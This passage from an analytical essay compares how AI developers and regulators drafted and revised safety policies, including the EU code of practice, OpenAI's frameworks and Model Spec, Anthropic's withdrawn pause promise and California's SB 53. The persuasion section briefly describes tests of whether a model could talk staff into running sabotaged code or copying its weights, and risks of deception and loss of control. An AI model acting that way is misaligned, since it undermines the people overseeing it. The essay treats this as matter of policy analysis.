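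The second round of comments is also less useful because the text is unfinished. NIST's account of the first round at least shows which general subjects it reconsidered. NIST has given no similar account for the comments that CDT and others sent in March 2025, since it would normally have described its response when it published the next version.

### A thousand participants in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice had a stronger legal basis and a deadline. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and signing the code is one way for them to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to write a framework that serves much the same purpose as a frontier AI safety policy. METR later drew on the code for its example framework.

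In July 2024 the Commission's AI Office invited model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to apply to help draft the code. It also held a public consultation, which drew nearly 430 responses. About a thousand participants joined an online opening meeting on 30 September and could then take part in four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models might pose. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text, and participants commented on it. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

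| Text | Date | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Until 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Until 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None |

The pace was demanding, especially for small organizations without policy staff. The comment period for the second draft included the Christmas holidays, and the first period was less than half as long as NIST's. The AI Act had called for the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, a date the chairs missed by more than two months. That deadline probably explains the short periods better than any wish to discourage comments.

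The chairs explained their general approach in the first draft and included questions about points they had not settled. This gave participants more direction than OpenAI had given readers of its beta. The chairs also presented their drafts at working group meetings, and issued the third with a summary and a website that made it easier to read. But their explanations dealt with themes rather than individual comments. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published the participants' written comments on the drafts, so outsiders have to look for copies posted by individual organizations.

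### How discrimination moved through the code

The treatment of discrimination shows what readers can learn from the successive drafts. In the first draft, the chairs included large-scale discrimination in their list of systemic risks, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. By the third draft, they had moved it to a separate list of risks for developers to consider. The main list, which every signatory had to address, then had four entries:

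- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Civil society groups objected that developers could now treat risks to fundamental rights as optional. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act made a similar complaint in a letter to the Commission. They could point to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is based partly on effects on fundamental rights. Supporters of the shorter list could reply that the code's most demanding tests should focus on dangers specific to the most capable models, and that other laws already prohibit discrimination.

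The final text is a compromise. Its list of specified risks has the same four entries, so discrimination was not restored. But signatories must also go through a process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A developer can conclude only after that process that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

The objections probably had some effect, since the chairs strengthened the provision after critics attacked it, but the drafts don't show which objection mattered. The chairs may have responded to civil society, to the members of Parliament, or to a lawyer's warning that the third draft fitted the Act poorly. A published reply to the main comments would also have helped signatories, who still have to judge how widespread discrimination must be before it counts as systemic.

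### Complaints about unequal access

In addition to the working groups, the AI Office invited providers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, an opportunity most participants did not have. In an April 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access and had helped to weaken the code. They contrasted the workshops with the larger meetings, where other participants had little time to speak and often had to vote online on which questions the chairs would answer.

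The AI Office had announced the workshops when it first invited participants, explaining that developers were the code's main addressees and promising to make minutes available to the other participants. The AI Act also distinguishes between the two groups, allowing the AI Office to invite model providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other industry "may support the process".

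This answer shows that the Commission was open about the arrangement and had a legal basis for it, but it doesn't fully address the complaint about how much influence the workshops gave developers. The drafters needed to know whether developers could carry out a test or protect a model's weights in a particular way. The EPA had a similar reason for talking to industry before it proposed its air pollution rules. But a company that explains why a test is impractical can also argue that it is unnecessary, and people who did not attend are poorly placed to respond.

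Detailed minutes would help other participants if they arrived before the next comment deadline, but they would help the general public only if the AI Office released them more widely. Without minutes, a reader can see that the chairs shortened the list of risks every signatory had to address, but not whether a developer asked for the change. The campaigners' claim that access weakened the code is plausible, but the drafts alone can't establish it, because civil society and academics also disagreed about which risks belonged in the text.

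### OpenAI's note about a "grown-up mode"

OpenAI's Model Spec covers more ordinary questions than a safety policy, such as when a model should refuse a request or how it should discuss politics. OpenAI published the first draft on 8 May 2024 with a feedback form that stayed open for two weeks. It does not appear to have published the responses, but it did explain some of the rules in comments beside them.

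In the first draft of the Model Spec, for example, OpenAI told its models not to produce material unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica and extreme gore. In a comment beside the rule, the company said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material in age-appropriate contexts, and that it wanted to understand what users and society expected.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025. The new rule still generally prohibited erotica and extreme gore but made exceptions for contexts such as creative writing, science and news. In another comment, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first release. It said it was still exploring the idea but ruled out harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes.

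Here OpenAI connected outside input to a particular provision, which it did not do when it revised its Preparedness Framework two months later. But OpenAI had raised the possibility before anyone used the form, so the feedback supported an idea it already had. Readers also can't tell how many people "many" refers to, how many objected, or whether the requests led to the new exceptions.

### The public input exercise of 2025

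OpenAI disclosed much more in August 2025, when it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in a range of countries. It did not ask them to edit the Model Spec. The exercise worked roughly as follows:

1. Participants read requests on subjects where people's values differ.
2. They ranked several possible answers to each request and explained their preferences.
3. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.
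4. Researchers looked at where the two rankings disagreed and turned recurring disagreements into proposed changes.
5. OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt.

This method reveals problems that a request for comments could miss. Few people would read a long document and propose an amendment to OpenAI, but most can say which of several answers they prefer and why. They can also object to a rule's result without knowing that the rule exists. But the researchers had to infer the amendments, and they may have mistaken a participant's dislike of an answer's tone for an objection to its content.

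OpenAI published the participants' rankings and explanations as a dataset, and described which proposals it had adopted, deferred or declined. It deferred, for example, a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, saying that this fitted its intended position but needed more research and product work. That explanation could matter to someone interpreting the existing rule, because it shows that OpenAI did not reject the change in principle.

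The dataset also lets outsiders check some of OpenAI's conclusions. They can look for disagreements the researchers overlooked, or see whether preferences differed between countries. They can't use it to find out what people would have said about other requests, because OpenAI selected both the requests and the possible answers. The US procedure under Section 553, by contrast, lets commenters raise any relevant point, including that the agency has asked the wrong question. The dataset also covers only about a thousand people, who can't represent everyone who uses OpenAI's models.

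The exercise shows that a developer can publish outside input and respond to it without giving up control of the text. The method would need some changes for a safety policy. A public survey could help a company decide how much risk people will accept in exchange for a useful model, but the company would need specialists to judge whether a particular laboratory test can detect a dangerous ability. It might have to withhold part of their advice because publishing it could help an attacker.

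Much of the advice about safety policies is less sensitive. SaferAI had publicly posted its suggestions about OpenAI's beta, so OpenAI could have explained, without disclosing anyone's private advice, why it kept outsiders off the Safety Advisory Group. It left that question unanswered, but four months later it published that kind of explanation for erotica.

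## What the drafting records can settle about meaning

Few provisions of the safety policies come with an explanation as clear as OpenAI's for deferring erotica in its Model Spec. The table below applies the five questions drawn from notice-and-comment rulemaking to each case, with the Treasury's investment rule as the benchmark.

| Case | Does earlier text survive? | Is outside input public, with names? | Did the drafters reply? | Can readers trace changes to causes? | Did the drafters give reasons at the time? |
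|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury investment rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | Published versions, most with redlines | Some advisers named, advice private | No | Rarely | Often |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Both versions | Only comments that their authors posted | No | Rarely | Often |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Published versions | METR thanked, advice private | No | No | Sometimes |
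| Meta's framework | Both versions | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| xAI's framework | Published versions, including two drafts | Four organizations named, advice private | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| British guidance of 2023 | Final text only | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Both drafts | Only letters that commenters posted | By theme | No | By theme |
| EU code of practice | All drafts | Only comments that participants posted | By theme | No | By theme |
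| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | Survey data only | Yes, to survey proposals | Sometimes | Often |

Replies to outsiders are the rarest part of the drafting records. Explanations are more common, because companies often explain a provision when they publish it, even if they haven't replied to anyone's feedback. Two disputes help test how much these explanations can settle about what a provision means.

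### Why persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. Version 2 dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI may have concluded that a persuasive model could not cause a catastrophe, or that other rules would deal with the danger better. If a future model turned out to be extraordinarily persuasive, OpenAI's staff would need to know which reason applied.

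In the beta, OpenAI measured this ability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could supply at almost no cost. Strong persuasion had been rare because it took a lot of work, such as a personal conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI gave a reason for each level:

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
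| Medium | Persuade as well as a typical opinion piece or an ordinary person in conversation | It would be like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

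The beta also explains why persuasion was on the list. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It counted deception and social engineering as persuasion, so two of its sample tests measured whether a model could talk employees into running sabotaged code or copying the model's weights. The category therefore covered the risk of losing control of a model as well as risks to elections.

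Other statements from the time suggest that OpenAI took the category seriously. Twelve days before the beta appeared, the head of the Preparedness team told a Senate forum that the team dealt specifically with catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). The Decoder quoted a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. But neither statement fills the main gap in the beta's reasoning, which is that OpenAI never explained how a manipulated election would lead to a catastrophe, defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

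When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it announced that it would handle these risks through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In version 2 itself, OpenAI added that many of the problems needed societal solutions and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion is probably measurable, since the beta listed nine ways to measure it. It may also meet the requirement that a harm be new, which covers outcomes that nobody could previously achieve at the same scale or cost. It most likely fails on severity. Version 2 requires a threat that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the sentence rejecting persuasion has a footnote to that definition.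 Persuasion might also fail the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because public opinion usually shifts slowly.

Both texts leave some questions open. OpenAI did not say whether its tests had shown models to be less persuasive than it feared, or why it left persuasion off the new list of research categories, which it created for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Parts of the old persuasion category are on that list under other names. Long-range autonomy now includes successful social engineering, and the category for undermining safeguards includes deception. The paragraph on persuasion does not mention either change.

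The record shows that OpenAI removed persuasion deliberately and meant to handle political manipulation through its product rules. A tester whose model talks employees into copying its weights can reasonably treat that as undermining safeguards. The record is much less useful for judging a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, because the beta called that ability critical and OpenAI's reasons for the removal are mostly about politics. Under the beta's rules, which OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) still presented as company policy that February, a persuasion score of high after mitigation would have blocked a release. Version 2 has no equivalent rule for persuasion.

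### The text of Anthropic's promise to pause

The second dispute is about how firmly Anthropic committed itself in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind. By October 2024 Anthropic had removed the sentence that stated this commitment explicitly, but it said in that revision's change log that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026, except in cases such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Critics say Anthropic broke a promise, while Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a "living document".

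Several parts of the 2023 text support the critics. Anthropic printed the promise in bold and predicted that the requirements for the next safety level would be "difficult, binding constraints". It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, which it would have had little reason to do if it regarded the pause as only an aspiration.

The same text supports Anthropic on a different point. The policy was to "evolve over time", and updates could include "course corrections" to existing safety levels. The procedure for changing the policy did not exempt the promise to pause.

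The emergency exception helps show what kind of amendment the drafters had in mind. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. Its example of a reason to loosen the policy substantially was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Describing such an extreme case would have had little point if ordinary commercial competition were enough to justify it. But the passage doesn't say that an emergency is the only acceptable reason for a large change.

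The text is clear about what Anthropic had to do while the promise was in force. It is less clear about when Anthropic could withdraw the promise, which is the subject of most of the later argument.

### What people said then and what they remember now

Early readers generally accepted the promise as stated. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post that reproduced the company's announcement, opened with congratulations to Anthropic for "making good commitments".

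Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the promise in stronger terms. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that someone complained that the first version did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence, and called the complaint lazy. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. His comments are good evidence of how at least one employee understood the text while it was in force, but they don't show what the board intended. Another participant questioned whether working through a list of security measures before carrying on really counted as a pause.

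The fullest later account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and led the work on version 3.0. He says a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies. He had hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards, give regulators tested practices to adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

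A passage Karnofsky wrote in 2023 gives some support to his memory of his own aims. Critics quoted it in the discussion beneath a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* because it welcomed the prospect of broad agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be good. Karnofsky replied that he had expected the agreement to lead to regulation, and the passage does mention well-enforced regulation as the hoped-for result. However, he can't say from experience what Anthropic's drafters meant in 2023, because he began advising the company about a year after it adopted the policy and joined full-time in January 2025.

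His memory is less reliable on what the policy contained. He writes that Anthropic "always" had language warning that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true of version 2.0. As Zvi quotes it, that version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The first version had only the emergency exception. Karnofsky may have been remembering ARC Evals' September 2023 post, which he helped write and which suggested a broader clause on competitors.

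Anthropic makes the opposite simplification in the introduction to its current policy, where it says the previous policy required it to reduce risks "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That description fits the 2023 promise fairly well, but not the clause on competitors in version 2.0. Without other sources, a reader who believed either of these 2026 accounts would get the history wrong.

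The critics also rely on memory. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He doesn't name the employees or reproduce the conversations. Hubinger's comment is easier to assess because it is in writing, and he now says he was defending the clarity of the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, claimed credit for calling the policy empty. In the comments on a copy of Zvi's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so in advance.

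By 2026, Karnofsky knew that governments had not adopted strict limits and that Anthropic might be unable to meet its higher safety levels without a long pause. Either fact could make a voluntary pause seem less central in retrospect than it had in 2023. He had also pushed for the revision for about a year, which gave him a reason to present it as consistent with the original idea, while his critics had a reason to remember the promise as absolute. One METR staff member in the discussion thought the organization's aims had been fairly constant, but admitted that "my memory is not great" and said they would not be surprised to learn that they had once put more weight on conditional commitments.

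A recollection is stronger evidence when it hurts the case of the person who offers it. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also describes the old policy as implying such a commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company no longer thought it made sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". His explanation makes most sense if the earlier commitments were unilateral.

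On balance, the record supports the critics' view that the 2023 promise required Anthropic to pause if the conditions arose, even if competitors were slower or less careful. The record does not show whether the drafters privately expected to withdraw the promise if it became too burdensome. Notes from 2023 might show this, especially if ARC Evals offered its clause on competitors and Anthropic turned it down.

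### Whether intent matters for a voluntary promise

One view is that the drafters' intent matters because somebody has to apply a policy's wording to cases nobody foresaw. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes these "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

A statement of intent can help settle what a threshold means, as with the one for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in training effort each year. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase.

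Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in one year, yet the overall pace hasn't changed. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". An employee who faces a slightly different case can reason from that purpose.

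A company's stated intent is a less reliable guide to what a policy means when the company announces it only while changing the text. In April, Anthropic had edited the same threshold to "better reflect our underlying intent". Outsiders would need an earlier statement of that intent to tell whether the edit corrected a drafting mistake or the company had changed its mind.

The opposing view is that readers may rely on the words alone. A company publishes a promise so that other people will believe it, and they can't take account of reservations they never saw. If private intentions could narrow a public promise, the company would get credit for a stronger commitment than it had to keep.

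American consumer law takes a similar approach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, set out its test in a policy statement of 1983. It asks three things:

1. Is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead?
2. Would it mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances?
3. Is it material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do about a product?

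If a company aims a claim mainly at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If reasonable consumers understand a claim in two ways and one meaning is false, the company can be liable for the false one. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Under this test, the important evidence about the pause is how its audience understood it. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, took it to mean that Anthropic would stop building models if their abilities outstripped its control. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger". Both descriptions date from 2026, but they match the plain wording of the 2023 text. A reasonable specialist who read the whole document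 would also have noticed the update procedure, and so might have expected a real pause while knowing that the board could change the rule.

That doesn't mean Anthropic broke the law. A promise about training future models may not be material to someone choosing a chatbot, and people who took jobs because of the policy were not acting as consumers. The timing of the change also matters. In 2004, the FTC accused Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, of weakening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to information it had already collected under the old ones. Anthropic says the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen when it announced its change. Zvi, who thinks the company broke important promises, gives it credit for saying so in advance.

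The two views suit different users, which reduces the conflict between them. Staff choosing between two reasonable readings of a threshold should consider what the drafters were trying to achieve, while outsiders deciding whether the company kept its word should start from what it told them. When the private intention is narrower than the public wording, the wording should take priority, since the company chose it. A reason that the company publishes alongside a provision is relevant under both views, because it records the drafters' purpose and is part of what a reasonable reader sees.

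### The case for a comment period

A comment period would give companies an occasion to publish such reasons before a dispute begins. The argument for one runs as follows:

1. A safety policy affects many people who have no part in writing it.
2. Some of them can see problems that the drafters have missed.
3. The company can fix these problems most easily before it adopts the text.
4. Its replies would show later readers what it meant.
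5. For important changes, these benefits outweigh the costs.

A company should therefore publish each important change as a draft with a redline, allow perhaps 30 days for comments, and answer the significant ones when it adopts the final text.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the risks these policies cover include mass deaths. OpenAI's beta supports the second, because outsiders spotted the flaw in its method of judging mitigations, whether or not OpenAI learned of it from them.

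A complaint by Karnofsky supports the third premise. He says people treated Anthropic's first policy as a "sacred cow" and regarded any loosening as dishonourable. Criticism of a draft would be easier to accept, because the company would not yet have promised anything. The dispute over the pause supports the fourth premise. A commenter in 2023 could have asked whether Anthropic would keep the promise if competitors pulled ahead, and either answer would have prevented much of the argument in 2026.

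Most objections are to the fifth premise. AI develops quickly, and a company may need to change its policy before a comment period ends. Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 between 27 and 43 days apart, so a 30-day wait each time would have been a serious burden. A company could reduce the burden by exempting minor clarifications and adopting urgent safeguards immediately, then taking comments afterwards. Delay is a weaker objection to comment periods for the largest changes. Karnofsky had argued for the approach in version 3.0 for about a year, so another month would probably have done little harm.

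Confidentiality is a problem for a minority of provisions. A company can't safely publish every detail of how a model might help someone make a weapon, and a useful comment might contain dangerous information. But companies already publish their thresholds, and NIST took comments on two drafts about preventing misuse. Vetted specialists could see the sensitive parts privately, and the company could publish their names and the subjects they discussed. The record would still have a gap, but a smaller one than most companies leave now.

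Organized commenters might also gain too much influence over the process. Industry sent most of the comments on the EPA's air pollution rules. Large customers and competing developers could likewise send a company many requests for looser thresholds, while advocacy groups organized letters on the other side. The usual reply is that a company should judge comments by their arguments, not their number. It could also require commenters to disclose who pays them, and survey people who would never write in, as OpenAI did for its Model Spec. Groups that can afford specialists would still have an advantage, but they can already lobby companies privately, and public comments would at least let other people see what they asked for.

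The most serious objection is that a company that asks for comments voluntarily can ignore the difficult ones and adopt the text it always intended to. An agency answers comments partly because a court may overturn its rule if it doesn't. A company might even use the consultation to make a weak policy look legitimate. Publishing the comments would limit this, because readers could see which ones the company had avoided. Replies can also be useful when the policy doesn't change, because critics learn why the company rejected their suggestions.

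Karnofsky's essay suggests the further objection that a comment period would hinder good revisions as well as bad ones. He argues that rigid commitments can push staff to satisfy the letter of a rule instead of doing more useful safety work, and that people should judge a change on its merits. A company that expected a public fight over every revision might keep an outdated rule, or promise less in the first place. This is a good reason to keep the procedure light. But people can judge a change on its merits only if they know what it is and why the company wants it, and with a comment period they would learn both before the decision.

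The case is therefore strongest for revisions that remove or weaken a commitment, since these are the changes readers most need explained and they are seldom too urgent to wait a month.

### What California requires when a framework changes

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If it materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't require a comment period. The developer may leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

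The law doesn't define "material" or specify how detailed a justification must be. Removing a capability threshold would almost certainly be material and correcting a typo would not, but a change such as OpenAI's from "all software projects" to "many" critical systems could be argued either way.

A company justifying a policy change decides which reasons to give and can leave out the alternatives it rejected, whereas an agency replying to comments has to address significant objections from other people, including ones it would prefer to avoid. A company can also adopt a change first and explain it up to 30 days later, when objections can affect only the next version.

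Published explanations that a company has clearly identified as its justification under SB 53 are hard to find. The nearest example is Anthropic's July 2026 change log for version 3.4. Under the previous version, all staff with regular clearance could see the complete text of the company's risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the complete text to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information might be both important to the assessment and too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grew.

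The entry gives the old rule, the new rule and a reason, as a useful justification should. But Anthropic may not have published it to comply with SB 53. The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses the law's requirements in separate documents. It named one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy. If only that framework counts under the law, Anthropic could make a large change to the better-known policy without being legally required to justify it, although it has published reasons so far.

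The July entry also leaves out an objection that a commenter might well have raised, which is that an improper redaction may be more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people can compare the complete report with the public version. Anthropic relies on employees who have seen the complete report to object if the public version hides too much, and for highly capable models the extent of the redactions helps determine whether an outside review is mandatory. Anthropic may have good reasons to think that 200 readers are enough, but SB 53 would not require it to address the objection.
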